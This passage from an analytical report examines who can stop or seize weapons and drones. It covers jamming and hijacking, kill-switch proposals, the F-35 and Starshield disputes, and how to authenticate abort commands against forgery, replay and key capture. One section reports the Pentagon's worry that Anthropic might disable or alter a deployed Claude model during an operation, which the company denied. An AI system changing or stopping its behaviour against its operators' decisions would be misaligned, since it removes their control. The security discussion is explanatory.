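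Ukraine claims to divert Russian drones in a similar way. Világgazdaság's *Riadóztat az északi ország, egymás után csapódnak be a drónok* (2026) cites an unnamed source in the Ukrainian general staff who boasted that the country's jamming had improved so much that it could divert Russian aircraft far more easily. The source said this two days after Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, but the timing does not prove that the jamming and the incursion were connected.

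### Seizing control

Diverting a drone gives an outsider less control than taking it over. Companies sell counter-drone systems that they say can take over common commercial models and land them. Armies have such equipment too. By spring 2023, Ukrainian forces believed that every Russian infantry platoon had at least one counter-drone system, and that these systems usually had the means to hijack drones as well as jam them.

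We cannot infer how often the equipment works from the fact that armies have it. Both armies use large numbers of commercial drones and home-built ones with unencrypted radios, so some have probably been seized, but there seems to be no reliable public count. Success against such drones would also be weak evidence that military links with authentication can be taken over.

### American testers against American weapons

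The best evidence that outsiders could take over well-funded military weapons comes from the military's own testers. In October 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed five years of these tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. The report found that testers playing the enemy had taken control of major weapon systems "relatively easily" and had gone largely undetected.

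Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found weaknesses that could defeat a mission in nearly all the weapons under development. OODA Loop's *GAO Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems* (2018) describes a case in which two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another case, testers succeeded with a technique that required little expertise. Many of the people responsible for the systems did not know about the break-ins and still believed the systems were secure.

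Some defences worked. The journalist Sean Lygaas noted that one system kept out unauthorised remote users, though not insiders. The tests covered only some weapons, and GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total.

All these tests are at least nine years old, and they included many kinds of weapon besides drones. The weapons were still in development, so their makers had time to fix the flaws the testers found. The results are therefore poor evidence of how secure American weapons are in 2026. They are more useful as evidence that an intruder can control a weapon system without its owner noticing, which means the count of real attacks may be too low.

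### How common each attack is

Blocking a drone's link is by far the most common form of interference. Jamming brought down almost a third of one team's flights, and soldiers on both sides routinely jam drones with equipment that one person can carry. A company can also block a link by withdrawing service, as has happened with the Starlink satellite network. Diversions by false navigation signals are much less common, with perhaps a dozen well-reported cases in 2026, and their cause is mostly inferred. Takeovers of advanced military drones are rarer still, and the most famous case is disputed after almost fifteen years. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a military weapon obeying a stop order forged by an outsider.

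This ranking partly reflects how hard each attack is. Jamming a link is much easier than forging an order that a military weapon will accept. The ranking also reflects what people can see and are willing to publish. Soldiers film jammed drones falling out of the sky and post the videos. An army that could forge its enemy's stop orders would keep quiet, because the enemy would fix the flaw as soon as it found out. The victim would also have reason to say nothing, to avoid revealing the weakness to others.

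Victims may often not know that an outsider has interfered with their drones. The United States discovered that militants were watching video from its Predator drones only because it captured a laptop. A munition that aborts or shuts down on a forged order could look to its operator as if it had been jammed or had broken down, and if it then crashes in enemy territory, the owner can't examine it. Secrecy therefore hides forged stops and takeovers much more than it hides jamming. Jamming is so common that forged stops and takeovers are very unlikely to outnumber it, even counting hidden cases. But the lack of confirmed forged stops is only weak evidence that military weapons would reject a forged order.

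## Can a supplier or network operator switch a weapon off?

A weapon's supplier or network operator may already have access that an enemy could get only by breaking in, and the government that approved the sale may be able to tell them how to use it. Some people think suppliers should be able to switch weapons off, because exported weapons can end up with people who should not have them.

### Switching off captured weapons

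In June 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft guns. ISIS used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and the United States began bombing equipment it had supplied. Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, responded in Scientific American with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. He argued that governments should consider building a remote kill switch into heavy weapons, as Apple had done with the iPhone to deter thieves.

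Zittrain discussed who might hold the switch. The simplest choice was the army receiving the weapons, which would have let Iraq disable its own lost tanks. If the supplying government held it instead, weapons would become a service rather than a product, and he expected many buyers to go elsewhere. He also imagined giving the switch to the United Nations Security Council, which could use it only when no permanent member objected.

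Zittrain's main safeguard was an expiry date. A weapon would keep working after that date only if it received a coded renewal from one of several satellites. Renewals would arrive automatically unless, for example, someone had stolen the weapon. In the Popular Science interview *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, he said that a hacker could at most keep a stolen weapon working past its date. That seems too optimistic, because an enemy who jammed the renewals for long enough would also disable the weapons, as would a supplier who stopped sending them. A long interval between renewals would help, since jamming a signal for weeks is much harder than jamming it for a few minutes, but it would also give a thief longer to use the weapon.

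Zittrain raised several objections himself. The switch might fail when the owner needed it or, worse, an enemy might hack it and disable weapons in the middle of a battle. He pointed out that tank crews start their engines without a key because keys are too easy to lose in combat. He also accepted that someone holding a captured weapon could eventually break the lock, and claimed only that doing so would take time and effort. Finally, he worried that governments that trusted the switch might export more weapons, which would leave the world worse off than before if captors then learned to bypass it.

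The security expert Bruce Schneier summarized the proposal in one sentence in a blog post, *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), and most readers who commented were hostile to it. Few gave credentials, but some of their arguments are good. One predicted that the switch would work only once, because enemies would then remove it from any weapon they captured. The same reader thought it virtually certain that an enemy would eventually forge the shutdown order through hacking, bribery or blackmail, and that the owner's own troops would then remove the switch too. Another noted that missiles can spend twenty years in storage with the power off, so they would have no power to run the clock for an expiry date.

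That reader also criticized a related idea Zittrain had mentioned, supplying Syrian rebels with anti-aircraft missiles that used GPS to check they were still in Syria. If the missile won't fire without a GPS signal, the Syrian government can protect its aircraft with a jammer. If it fires anyway, a terrorist with a jammer can use it in another country. Several readers preferred having troops blow up equipment before the enemy takes it. That is already standard practice, but the Iraqi army's flight from Mosul shows that it doesn't always happen.

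Autonomous weapons add a further problem, because captors may not understand them. Kwik (2023), in *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups*, warns that AI can fail unexpectedly in places it was not designed or tested for, so a group might attack civilians through ignorance without ever intending to. Kwik finds that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require states to review weapons they make only for transfer, or to give recipients technical training. He recommends closing both gaps and argues that suppliers have strategic reasons to do so even if they care little about the law.

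These measures would help most when a state deliberately arms an insurgent group. They would help less when a group captures weapons, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan in 2021, because the supplier would not have trained that group. A kill switch might help in that case. Yoon (2023), in *A Match Made in Hell?*, doubts that states have as much control as Kwik assumes, because armed groups can increasingly buy suitable drones commercially. A switch in exported military weapons would have no effect on those drones.

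### The F-35 dispute

One of Schneier's readers thought a kill switch could work only in a weapon that needs so much software that bypassing the switch would be useless. The reader's example was the F-35, a piloted American stealth fighter that many allied countries fly. The reader also asked which country would want to buy weapons that the United States could disarm whenever it liked.

In March 2025, after President Trump cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, buyers of the F-35 began asking whether Washington could disable their jets remotely, and newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain discussed the question. Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) quotes the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme as saying, "There is no kill switch". Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that the United States could ground the jets remotely.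 The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block its F-35s from outside and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence.

Those who denied that the F-35 has a kill switch had an interest in doing so, since the United States wants to sell the aircraft and the buyers have to justify an expensive purchase. Most buyers would also struggle to find a hidden function, because only Israel has negotiated the right to install its own software (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025, *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*). Trevithick and Rogoway openly describe how much the buyers depend on Washington, but they found no evidence of a switch either. The claim that one exists is therefore unsupported, though nobody outside the programme can rule it out.

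Foreign owners' dependence on the United States is well documented. Many of the jet's electronic components are in sealed boxes that owners must send to designated facilities for repair. Before each mission, an American-controlled computer network loads the aircraft with files on enemy air defences, which help the pilot choose a route that avoids detection. A US Air Force unit provides the means to program and test these files for eleven foreign buyers, and American policy forbids those buyers from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Breaking Defense that without software updates the jets could still fly, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. Without American spare parts and technicians, the jets would not fly for long.

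Withholding support is much slower than a remote stop. It could ground a fleet over time, but it could not call off a strike that had already begun. A buyer can prepare by stockpiling parts, or can strip some jets to keep others flying. But withholding support would avoid one risk of building a shutdown receiver into the F-35, which is that an enemy might learn to forge the orders.

This distinction applies less clearly to the computer network, because the network reaches every jet that uses it. Trevithick and Rogoway say a cyberattack could use the network to feed in bad data or disrupt operations. They add that the United States might do this deliberately to ground a customer's jets, but they are unsure whether it is feasible and note that it would breach the contract.

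The United States has already used slower forms of pressure than a remote shutdown. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld aircraft that Turkey had paid for. By March 2025 Portugal and Canada were publicly reconsidering their F-35 plans. Canada had planned to buy nearly 90 of the jets but had a firm contract for only 16. Justin Bronk, of the Royal United Services Institute, thought worries about the F-35 were partly misdirected, because a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions has bigger problems than the jet's software.

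The argument resumed in February 2026, when Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on the radio that it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning to modify its software without the maker's permission. He refused to explain. The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) replied that the jet's cryptography and its need for continuing support strictly limit what a buyer can change. Even a successful jailbreak would not provide spare parts. According to TechSpot, Tuinman also argued that the dependence is mutual, because the Americans need engines that Rolls-Royce makes in Britain. The example was poor because the American company Pratt & Whitney supplies the F-35's engines.

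### Starlink in Ukraine

A company that carries a weapon's command link can act much faster than one that supplies its spare parts. Ukraine has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

The best-known dispute from that year concerns a Ukrainian attack with explosive sea drones on the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during the attack. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had already been off and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. In July 2025 Reuters reported that, according to its sources, Musk had ordered a cut in coverage in late September 2022 that affected parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Troops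 lost contact with their drones, and a Ukrainian official said that an attempt to surround a Russian position failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, a supplier cut off an army's service during an operation, which is more serious than refusing to extend coverage, as Musk did in Crimea.

In February 2026 SpaceX used the same kind of control against Russia. Russian troops had obtained terminals through intermediaries and begun fitting them to attack drones, which let operators steer the drones far beyond the range of an ordinary radio. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX restricted service in the country to terminals on an approved list. Russian units along much of the front lost their connections, and some Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals also lost theirs for a time.

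Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres over five days in the middle of that month, according to an AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute thought the counter-attacks were probably exploiting Russia's loss of Starlink. It is hard to say how much the cut-off contributed, because Russia was also restricting Telegram, a messaging service that its soldiers used. But the case shows that a supplier can cut off an entire army's communications link within days, without jamming signals or forging orders.

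Ukraine was affected again that autumn. Its medium-range drones, which attack Russian supply lines, depend heavily on Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On 14 October Serhiy Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, reported that Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones now worked only at speeds up to 100 mph (about 160 km/h). He said that the armed forces received no warning and that the change disrupted a number of missions (The Insider, *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*).

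The cap hurt Ukraine's air defences most. Russia's jet-powered Shaheds can fly at more than 400 km/h, and Ukraine had recently found an effective way to intercept them with fast drones steered through Starshield. A drone that must stay below 160 km/h to keep its connection has little chance of catching one. Ukraine asked for an end to the cap or access to an aviation version of the service, which has no speed limit but costs far more, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*.

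Service returned to normal on 24 October. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that drone units again faced a 100 mph cap over Russian-occupied areas from 10 November. Slower drones are easier to shoot down, and units often need more of them to hit the same target. One officer, Vladyslav Oliinyk, said his battalion had given up some missions, including missile interceptions. No public figure appears to exist for the missed interceptions or the damage that followed.

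Nobody has accepted responsibility for either cap, and the accounts of the first one conflict:

- Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the American military or the president.
- Two US officials and a Western official said that the White House had told the Pentagon to slow the service, according to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026). A senior US official denied that the president had made such a request.
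- Trump said that he had not ordered the cap and did not think Musk was responsible.
- Mint reports that Musk himself ordered it, and that Trump asked him to restore the service after a backlash that included members of Congress.

The timing suggests a political motive. Five days before the cap appeared, Trump's advisers had told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by their continued attacks on Russian oil refineries. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show who ordered the cap. But if Trump did have to ask Musk to restore the service, SpaceX controlled the cap in practice, whatever the contract said.

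Musk promised in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine. Boserup points out in *Who Decides Whether Ukraine's Drones Can Fly?* that a terminal can stay connected while the weapon that relies on it becomes useless. A promise not to switch a service off therefore protects an army very little unless it also covers speed, area and type of use.

A speed cap cuts the link between a drone and its operator when the drone flies too fast, but it doesn't order the drone to stop. The drone then does whatever it is programmed to do when it loses its link. The operator can no longer call off the attack, so a supplier that restricts the link to limit strikes could end up blocking the owner's own stop command. Anyone who broke into the supplier's management system might be able to cut links on a large scale, as attackers did by disabling Viasat's modems in 2022.

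The caps also revived the F-35 argument. TGRT Haber's *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin*, which draws on The Japan Times, cites analysts who think Ukraine's experience has shaken allies' trust in American technology. They advise allies to reduce their dependence gradually by investing in their own drones and autonomous systems, despite the high cost. Ukraine is looking at satellite networks from Amazon and the French company Eutelsat, but Eutelsat's network cannot yet replace Starshield for fast military drones.

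### The American rule against a vendor's switch

The United States has tried to prevent suppliers from switching off weapons used by American forces. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It orders them to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

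The clause is unusually strict because it covers what a vendor is able to do as well as what it does. Since a company that runs a model on its own servers can always refuse access, the clause, taken literally, would require agencies to run critical models on computers that the vendor cannot reach. But it lets agencies comply "through contractual clauses or other means", and a contract can only forbid a company to use a switch, not remove the switch or stop an intruder from finding it.

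The wording also leaves unclear whether a vendor may disable a system with government approval. In the memorandum, the phrase about knowledge and approval seems to apply only to modifying a system, so the memorandum may bar vendors from disabling one under any circumstances. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), instead describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval. On that reading, a vendor could keep a shutdown switch if it used the switch only with permission.

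Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The government therefore wants to be able to stop its own systems and to prevent anyone else from doing so. The clause protects AI systems but does not mention satellite links, so it is unclear whether it would cover a network operator that cut off an American drone, as happened to Ukraine's drones when they lost Starshield.

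### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum followed a dispute about this kind of control. Anthropic, an American AI company, had supplied its Claude models for use on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued in March.

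In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector work, replied in a sworn declaration that the company had no back door or remote kill switch in the deployed model, that its staff could not log in to military systems to alter or stop the model, and that any update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider.

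In preliminary rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures in late March, and an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Ramasamy's declaration directly addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, and the Pentagon could check it by examining its own network. It addresses the fear of a gradual change less well. The vendor trains each new version, and a customer approving an update may not notice a subtle change in the model's behaviour, because nobody can yet determine a model's full behaviour from its code. Testing reduces that risk but does not remove it. The Pentagon could avoid the risk by keeping a version it has already tested, but it would then miss the vendor's improvements and security fixes, much like an air force flying F-35s without updates.

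## Can a stop command be made secure?

American test ranges have used remote stop commands for decades. If a rocket or missile veers off course during a test, a safety officer on the ground can send a radio command that sets off an explosive charge on board or shuts down the engine. Engineers call this flight termination. The command must work every time the safety officer sends it, and nobody else should be able to trigger it. An army needs the same from a stop command on a munition. The ranges have published much more about how they secure their commands than armed forces have about how they secure theirs.

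### From tones to encrypted orders

The standard system sends a few audio tones in a simple sequence. The *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) by the Range Commanders Council, which sets common rules for American test ranges, explains that the ranges protected this system with very powerful transmitters. The receivers lock onto the strongest signal, so these transmitters were meant to override any other. This works well against accidental interference, but the receiver never checks who sent the tones.

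For more sensitive launches, the ranges had a second system that used a pattern of eleven characters, each made of tones. The National Security Agency, which makes codes for the US government, assigned the pattern. Crews never broadcast the real pattern before launch, because someone could have recorded it. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow and Arce, 2008) calls this system "secure but not encrypted".

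On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, was flying over California when another team tested a termination signal from a base in Nevada. The manufacturer's programme manager told the reporter Guy Norris that the drone was high enough to pick up the signal from more than 250 km away. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, the drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps to put it into a spiral. The crash destroyed the $45 million aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that the rules required teams to coordinate their frequencies only within one training area, and the two bases were in different areas.

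This accident is the closest well-documented case to someone stopping a military drone with a forged command. The sender belonged to the same air force and meant no harm, but the drone could not check whether the command was intended for it. An enemy who sent the same signal would presumably have brought it down too.

Tow and Arce list the crash, criticism from NASA's inspector general and the accidental termination of a target missile in 2001 among the events that led to an encrypted system. On 16 October 2007, testers in Florida used the new system to end the flight of an air-to-air missile. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), the current edition of a rulebook known as RCC 319, drops the eleven-character system but still includes test requirements for the older plain tone receivers as well as encrypted ones.

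### One stop order, step by step

Suppose the army that launched a munition at the depot now wants to abort the strike, and the munition authenticates its orders. A typical design works like this:

1. Before launch, a technician loads a secret key into the munition. The operator's console holds the same key.
2. The operator presses the abort button. The console writes a short message that identifies the munition, the action and the number of the order, say 18.
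3. The console combines the message and the key in a mathematical function to produce a tag, a number of fixed length. If anyone changes even one digit of the message, the old tag no longer fits, and the tag does not reveal the key.
4. The console transmits the message with its tag.
5. The munition runs the same function on the message with its own copy of the key. If the result differs from the tag it received, it discards the order.
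6. If the two match, the munition checks that the order is addressed to it and that 18 is higher than the number of the last order it accepted. It then stores the new number and aborts the attack.

The ranges' encrypted system achieves the same result slightly differently, by scrambling the whole message with the key. The receiver unscrambles it and checks that certain parts contain the expected values. The encryption is meant to prove who sent the order. Hiding the order itself has little value because, as the Range Commanders Council points out, a missile's explosion is obvious anyway.

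The order number prevents replay, the reuse of a recorded order. In an example from the council's study, an outsider records a genuine arming order during tests before the flight, then transmits it during the flight with a stronger signal than the range's. By then the receiver has accepted an order with a higher number, so it ignores the recording. Crews can therefore rehearse with real orders before launch, which was too risky with the old tone patterns.

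Numbering the orders doesn't protect against a genuine order that arrives late. An outsider could record an abort order while jamming it, then transmit the recording an hour later. Because the munition never received the original, it would accept the recording unless a newer order had reached it first. By then the owner might want the attack to go ahead. A timestamp solves this, because the munition can reject any order more than a few seconds old. But the munition then needs a reliable clock, and a clock that takes its time from satellite navigation can be spoofed.

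### How long guessing would take

An outsider without the key could try to guess the tag. A tag of 64 bits has 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion. Someone who tries 1,000 a second, without repeating any, has an even chance of success after trying half of them:

2^63 ÷ 1,000 per second ≈ 9.2 × 10^15 seconds ≈ 290 million years

The same attacker could make about 32 million guesses in the nine hours a Harop can stay in the air, with a roughly one in 570 billion chance of success.

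Shorter checks are weaker but can still be good enough. The council's design used 40 bits for authentication, on the NSA's advice, so a random message has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of passing. An attacker who made 1,000 guesses a second for nine hours would have about one chance in 34,000 of succeeding. Convenience can weaken the check further. The council calculated that if a rocket crosses eight ranges and its receiver accepts orders from any of them, only 37 of the 40 bits still count, which makes guessing eight times easier.

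No competent attacker would try to guess the authentication tag, because it would be far quicker to copy a key, bribe someone who has access to one, or break into the operator's console. Once the tag is long enough, making it longer adds almost no security, and the owner does better to spend money protecting keys and consoles.

### What a captured munition gives away

The NSA encouraged the ranges to use one key for several missions, provided they kept every receiver holding the key in a controlled place while the key was in use. Engineers might be able to build a receiver from which the key can't be extracted, but the NSA treated that as a question of how much risk to accept. This is reasonable on a test range, where the owner guards the receivers and controls the ground they fall on. In war, an army sends weapons carrying its receivers into enemy territory, and the enemy can recover those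 that don't explode.

Suppose the army buys 5,000 munitions and loads the same key into all of them. Any console can then command any munition, and a single order can stop them all. But an enemy who extracts the key from one dud can forge stop commands for the other 4,999 until the army changes the key. If the same key also authenticates steering orders, the enemy may also be able to take control of the munitions.

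The army could instead give each munition its own key. An enemy who recovers a dud then learns only that munition's key. The console can calculate each key from one master key and the munition's serial number, but an enemy who captures a console with the master key gets every key. Stopping 1,000 munitions at a ceasefire also takes 1,000 separate orders, each of which has to arrive.

Public-key signatures let a munition check orders without storing any secret. The owner signs each order with a private key, and the munition holds a mathematically linked public key that can check signatures but not create them. The owner can still stop the whole fleet with one signed order, but an enemy who takes apart every dud on the battlefield will find nothing that helps forge an order to another munition.

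Signatures have drawbacks too. A common type is 512 bits long, eight times the length of a 64-bit tag, so it takes longer to send and is more likely to be corrupted by interference. Someone who steals the signing key can stop every munition that accepts it. The army can limit this risk by giving each unit its own signing key, so that a lost console exposes only that unit's munitions. For cheap weapons that regularly fall into enemy hands, signatures look like the best of these options. The extra calculation is a small burden for a munition with enough computing power to recognise targets on video.

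Public-key cryptography could also make storage easier. Tow and Arce note that staff using the ranges' encrypted system have to keep its receivers and key-loading devices in locked cabinets or controlled rooms. Infantry units would find this difficult with thousands of munitions. A munition that holds only a public key contains no secret, but the army still has to stop anyone from replacing that key with their own.

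The ranges chose Triple DES, which applies an older cipher called DES three times, because computers could by then break DES alone within hours. A munition's cipher could likewise become breakable during twenty years in storage, so the owner needs a secure way to replace the software as well as the keys.

### Approval by several people

An owner can guard against a stolen key or a disloyal operator by requiring several people to approve a stop. For example, the owner can split the authority among three officers so that any two of them can issue the order together.

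Dividing the stop command among several officers can make it more dependable as well as harder to forge. Suppose each officer has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in time, and an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining any one officer's part.

| Who has to approve | Chance the owner can send a stop | Chance the enemy can forge one |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90% | 5% |
| Both of two officers | 81% | 0.25% |
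| Any two of three officers | 97% | 0.7% |

The figures hold only if the officers' chances are independent. If all three work in one building or log in through one network, a single break-in or power cut could affect them all, and much of the advantage disappears.

Approval also takes time. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the American launch process at two minutes for land-based nuclear missiles and twelve for those on submarines, even though few military procedures are rehearsed as much. A loitering munition's final dive takes far less time, so an operator who sees children run towards the target can't wait for a second officer to approve a stop command.

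Electronic checks need not cause much delay. When the council surveyed Cape Canaveral, an unsecured termination order took effect in about a quarter of a second. A secured order took about one second for uncrewed launches and two for crewed ones. The council wanted the new receivers to process a message in less than a twentieth of a second.

The number of approvals should therefore depend on how much harm a false order could do. One operator should be able to abort a single attack, because the munition can usually attack again. An order that destroys every munition in the air should require more approvals, because a forged one could lose a battle and the owner will rarely need a real one so urgently that a few minutes' delay would matter.

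### A channel that can only stop

The command link on a munition like the Harop carries both target selection and the abort order. A designer could add a second, simpler receiver with its own key and connect it only to the part that stops the weapon, such as a switch that prevents the warhead from arming. If this channel is truly separate, an outsider who breaks into it can disarm the munition but not retarget it. The separation also lets the owner stop the munition after an outsider has taken over the main link or the targeting software has failed.

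Flight termination works largely on this principle. A NASA drawing of the encrypted system shows two receivers on the vehicle, each with its own power supply and safety device leading to the mechanism that ends the flight. The council's requirements limited each receiver to about 250 cubic centimetres and 510 grams. A receiver that size would be a large load for a backpack-sized quadcopter, though a small one for a Harop. A drone's receiver could probably be lighter, since it would not have to survive a rocket launch.

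The separation can weaken as designers give the receiver other jobs. On some vehicles it also sends orders to the flight computer, such as telling a pilotless aircraft to begin a programmed landing. The council also asked whether new designs could carry up to 16 additional commands, for ranges that use the link to give the vehicle other instructions. Each added command is one more that an intruder could send. Shared software can also defeat the separation. If one update system can rewrite both the stop receiver and the guidance computer, an intruder who gets into that system can alter both.

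Even a truly separate channel may let an outsider influence where the weapon comes down. The Global Hawk dived into the desert soon after it received the signal. Someone who could time such an order could choose roughly what the aircraft hit. An order that only disarms the warhead carries less of this risk, although a falling munition can still injure people.

### Why nuclear missiles can't be called back

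American nuclear missiles often carry a destruct charge on test flights, but operational ones do not. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, trace this to the Cold War. They cite the writer Eric Schlosser's finding that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused a destruct mechanism because the Soviets might learn to detonate every missile in flight.

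In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if either launched a nuclear weapon by accident, it would make every effort to destroy the weapon or make it harmless. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) pointed out that the United States had never built the means to do so. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, searched several archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea.

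Frankel proposed a system that would detect every launch and report it to a control centre. If nobody had authorised the launch, the centre would send a destruct code by satellite and warn the target country, which could then watch the missile being destroyed. The code would be a random number matching one stored in the missile. An enemy who intercepted one code would learn nothing about the others. With 32 bits there are about four billion possible codes, so an enemy allowed 100 tries would have roughly one chance in 43 million of guessing the right one. Limiting the tries, however, would let an outsider use them all up with wrong codes before the owner's order arrived.

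The main objection was that an enemy might obtain the codes by espionage. Frankel suggested storing them in separate places, changing them periodically and splitting each one so that several centres had to combine their parts. He accepted that these measures would not reduce the risk to zero, and quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." He therefore proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct mechanism. The control centre could send this code once a president had irreversibly decided to attack, making any stolen destruct codes useless.

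The second code largely answers the objection for a deliberate attack, provided that it reaches the missiles. It doesn't help when a president launches because of a warning that may be false. Frankel wanted the destruct mechanism to stay active then, since the extra minutes of flight might reveal the mistake. But if the warning was real, an enemy with stolen codes could destroy the missiles during the war. The second code also needs protection. Someone who launched a missile without permission could use it to stop the owner from destroying the missile, which is why Frankel suggested keeping the code high in the chain of command.

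Allen and Levin revived the case for a remote stop, arguing that engineers can now secure a radio channel far better than they could during the Cold War. They would load new codes just before launch, and they acknowledge that their plan assumes nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. That assumption matters more than the strength of the cipher, which was already adequate in Frankel's design.

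Nuclear forces do trust codes before launch. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes how the Pentagon's war room sends the president's launch order to the crews with authentication and unlock codes. If an enemy forged such an order, the crews would have a chance to notice something wrong, whereas a missile in flight has no crew to check a command. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force's software safeguards make it far easier to prevent a launch than to allow one. The Air Force has no way to stop a missile after launch.

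The best-known of these codes are for permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the locks protect weapons in transit and storage and prevent anyone who seizes one from detonating it. Their use shows that armed forces will accept an electronic lock inside a weapon they may urgently need, though not readily. The US Navy's nuclear weapons still had none in 1990, some thirty years after the first locks were installed on American weapons overseas, and Frankel found retired submarine commanders implacably opposed to them.

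These locks don't prove that a remote stop would be secure, because they operate before launch and don't require the weapon to accept radio orders in flight. They also keep a warhead inert if the unlock code never arrives, whereas a weapon that relies on a remote stop may go on to attack if it never receives the order.

The refusal to put stop commands on nuclear missiles reflects the high stakes and doesn't prove that a secure stop is impossible. A nuclear force deters an enemy only if the enemy expects its missiles to arrive, so even a small chance of losing them all at once may be unacceptable. An army can tolerate losing some loitering munitions to forged stop commands, as it already does to jamming. A single key or console that could stop all of them is a greater concern.

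### Orders that never arrive

Authentication stops forgery, but it doesn't help a genuine command get through jamming. The council stated that encryption does nothing against jamming, whether deliberate or accidental. Encryption can even make a weak signal slightly less useful, because if interference changes one digit of an encrypted order, the whole message decrypts into nonsense and the receiver rejects a genuine stop command. The ranges' system therefore includes extra digits that let the receiver repair a limited number of errors.

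Getting an order through depends largely on signal strength. Brigham Young University engineers simulated interference from radars and other radios for the council. Too many messages failed when the order's signal was weak relative to the interference, but the failures stopped above a certain relative strength. A test range can usually stay above that threshold with a powerful transmitter. An army attacking a distant target has more difficulty, because radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the owner's transmitter is 200 km from the munition and a jammer is 2 km away, the owner has to transmit about 10,000 times as much power for the two signals to arrive equally strong. Antennas that concentrate the signal on the munition, or a relay aircraft closer to it, can reduce this disadvantage.

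Repeating the command also helps. Frankel's calculations allowed for sending each destruct code six times, so a brief burst of interference would not have blocked it. But a jammer that keeps transmitting can block every copy. The army at the depot could then send a valid order with an unbreakable signature, and the munition would still do whatever it had been programmed to do when no order arrives.

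## What should a weapon do when the link goes silent?

On 4 September 2017, a US Air Force crew lost its satellite link to an MQ-1B Predator in US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East. The crew never restored the link, and the drone disappeared. Aviation Today (2019) reported that the Air Force, more than a year later, still attributed the failure to "unknown reasons".

A drone's software is unlikely to identify why the link went silent if investigators can't work it out afterwards. Jamming, a hill in the way, a broken radio and a destroyed control station can all look the same to the receiver. The designer therefore has to decide before launch what the drone will do when it loses the link, usually without knowing what the cause will be.

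George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that manufacturers and operators program different lost-link procedures, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict what a drone will do. A single standard would help controllers, but an army has a reason to avoid one, because an enemy who knows how a munition responds to silence can jam it to get that response. Keeping the response secret won't protect the army for long, since the enemy can jam a few munitions and watch what they do.

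### Stop, carry on, go home or wait

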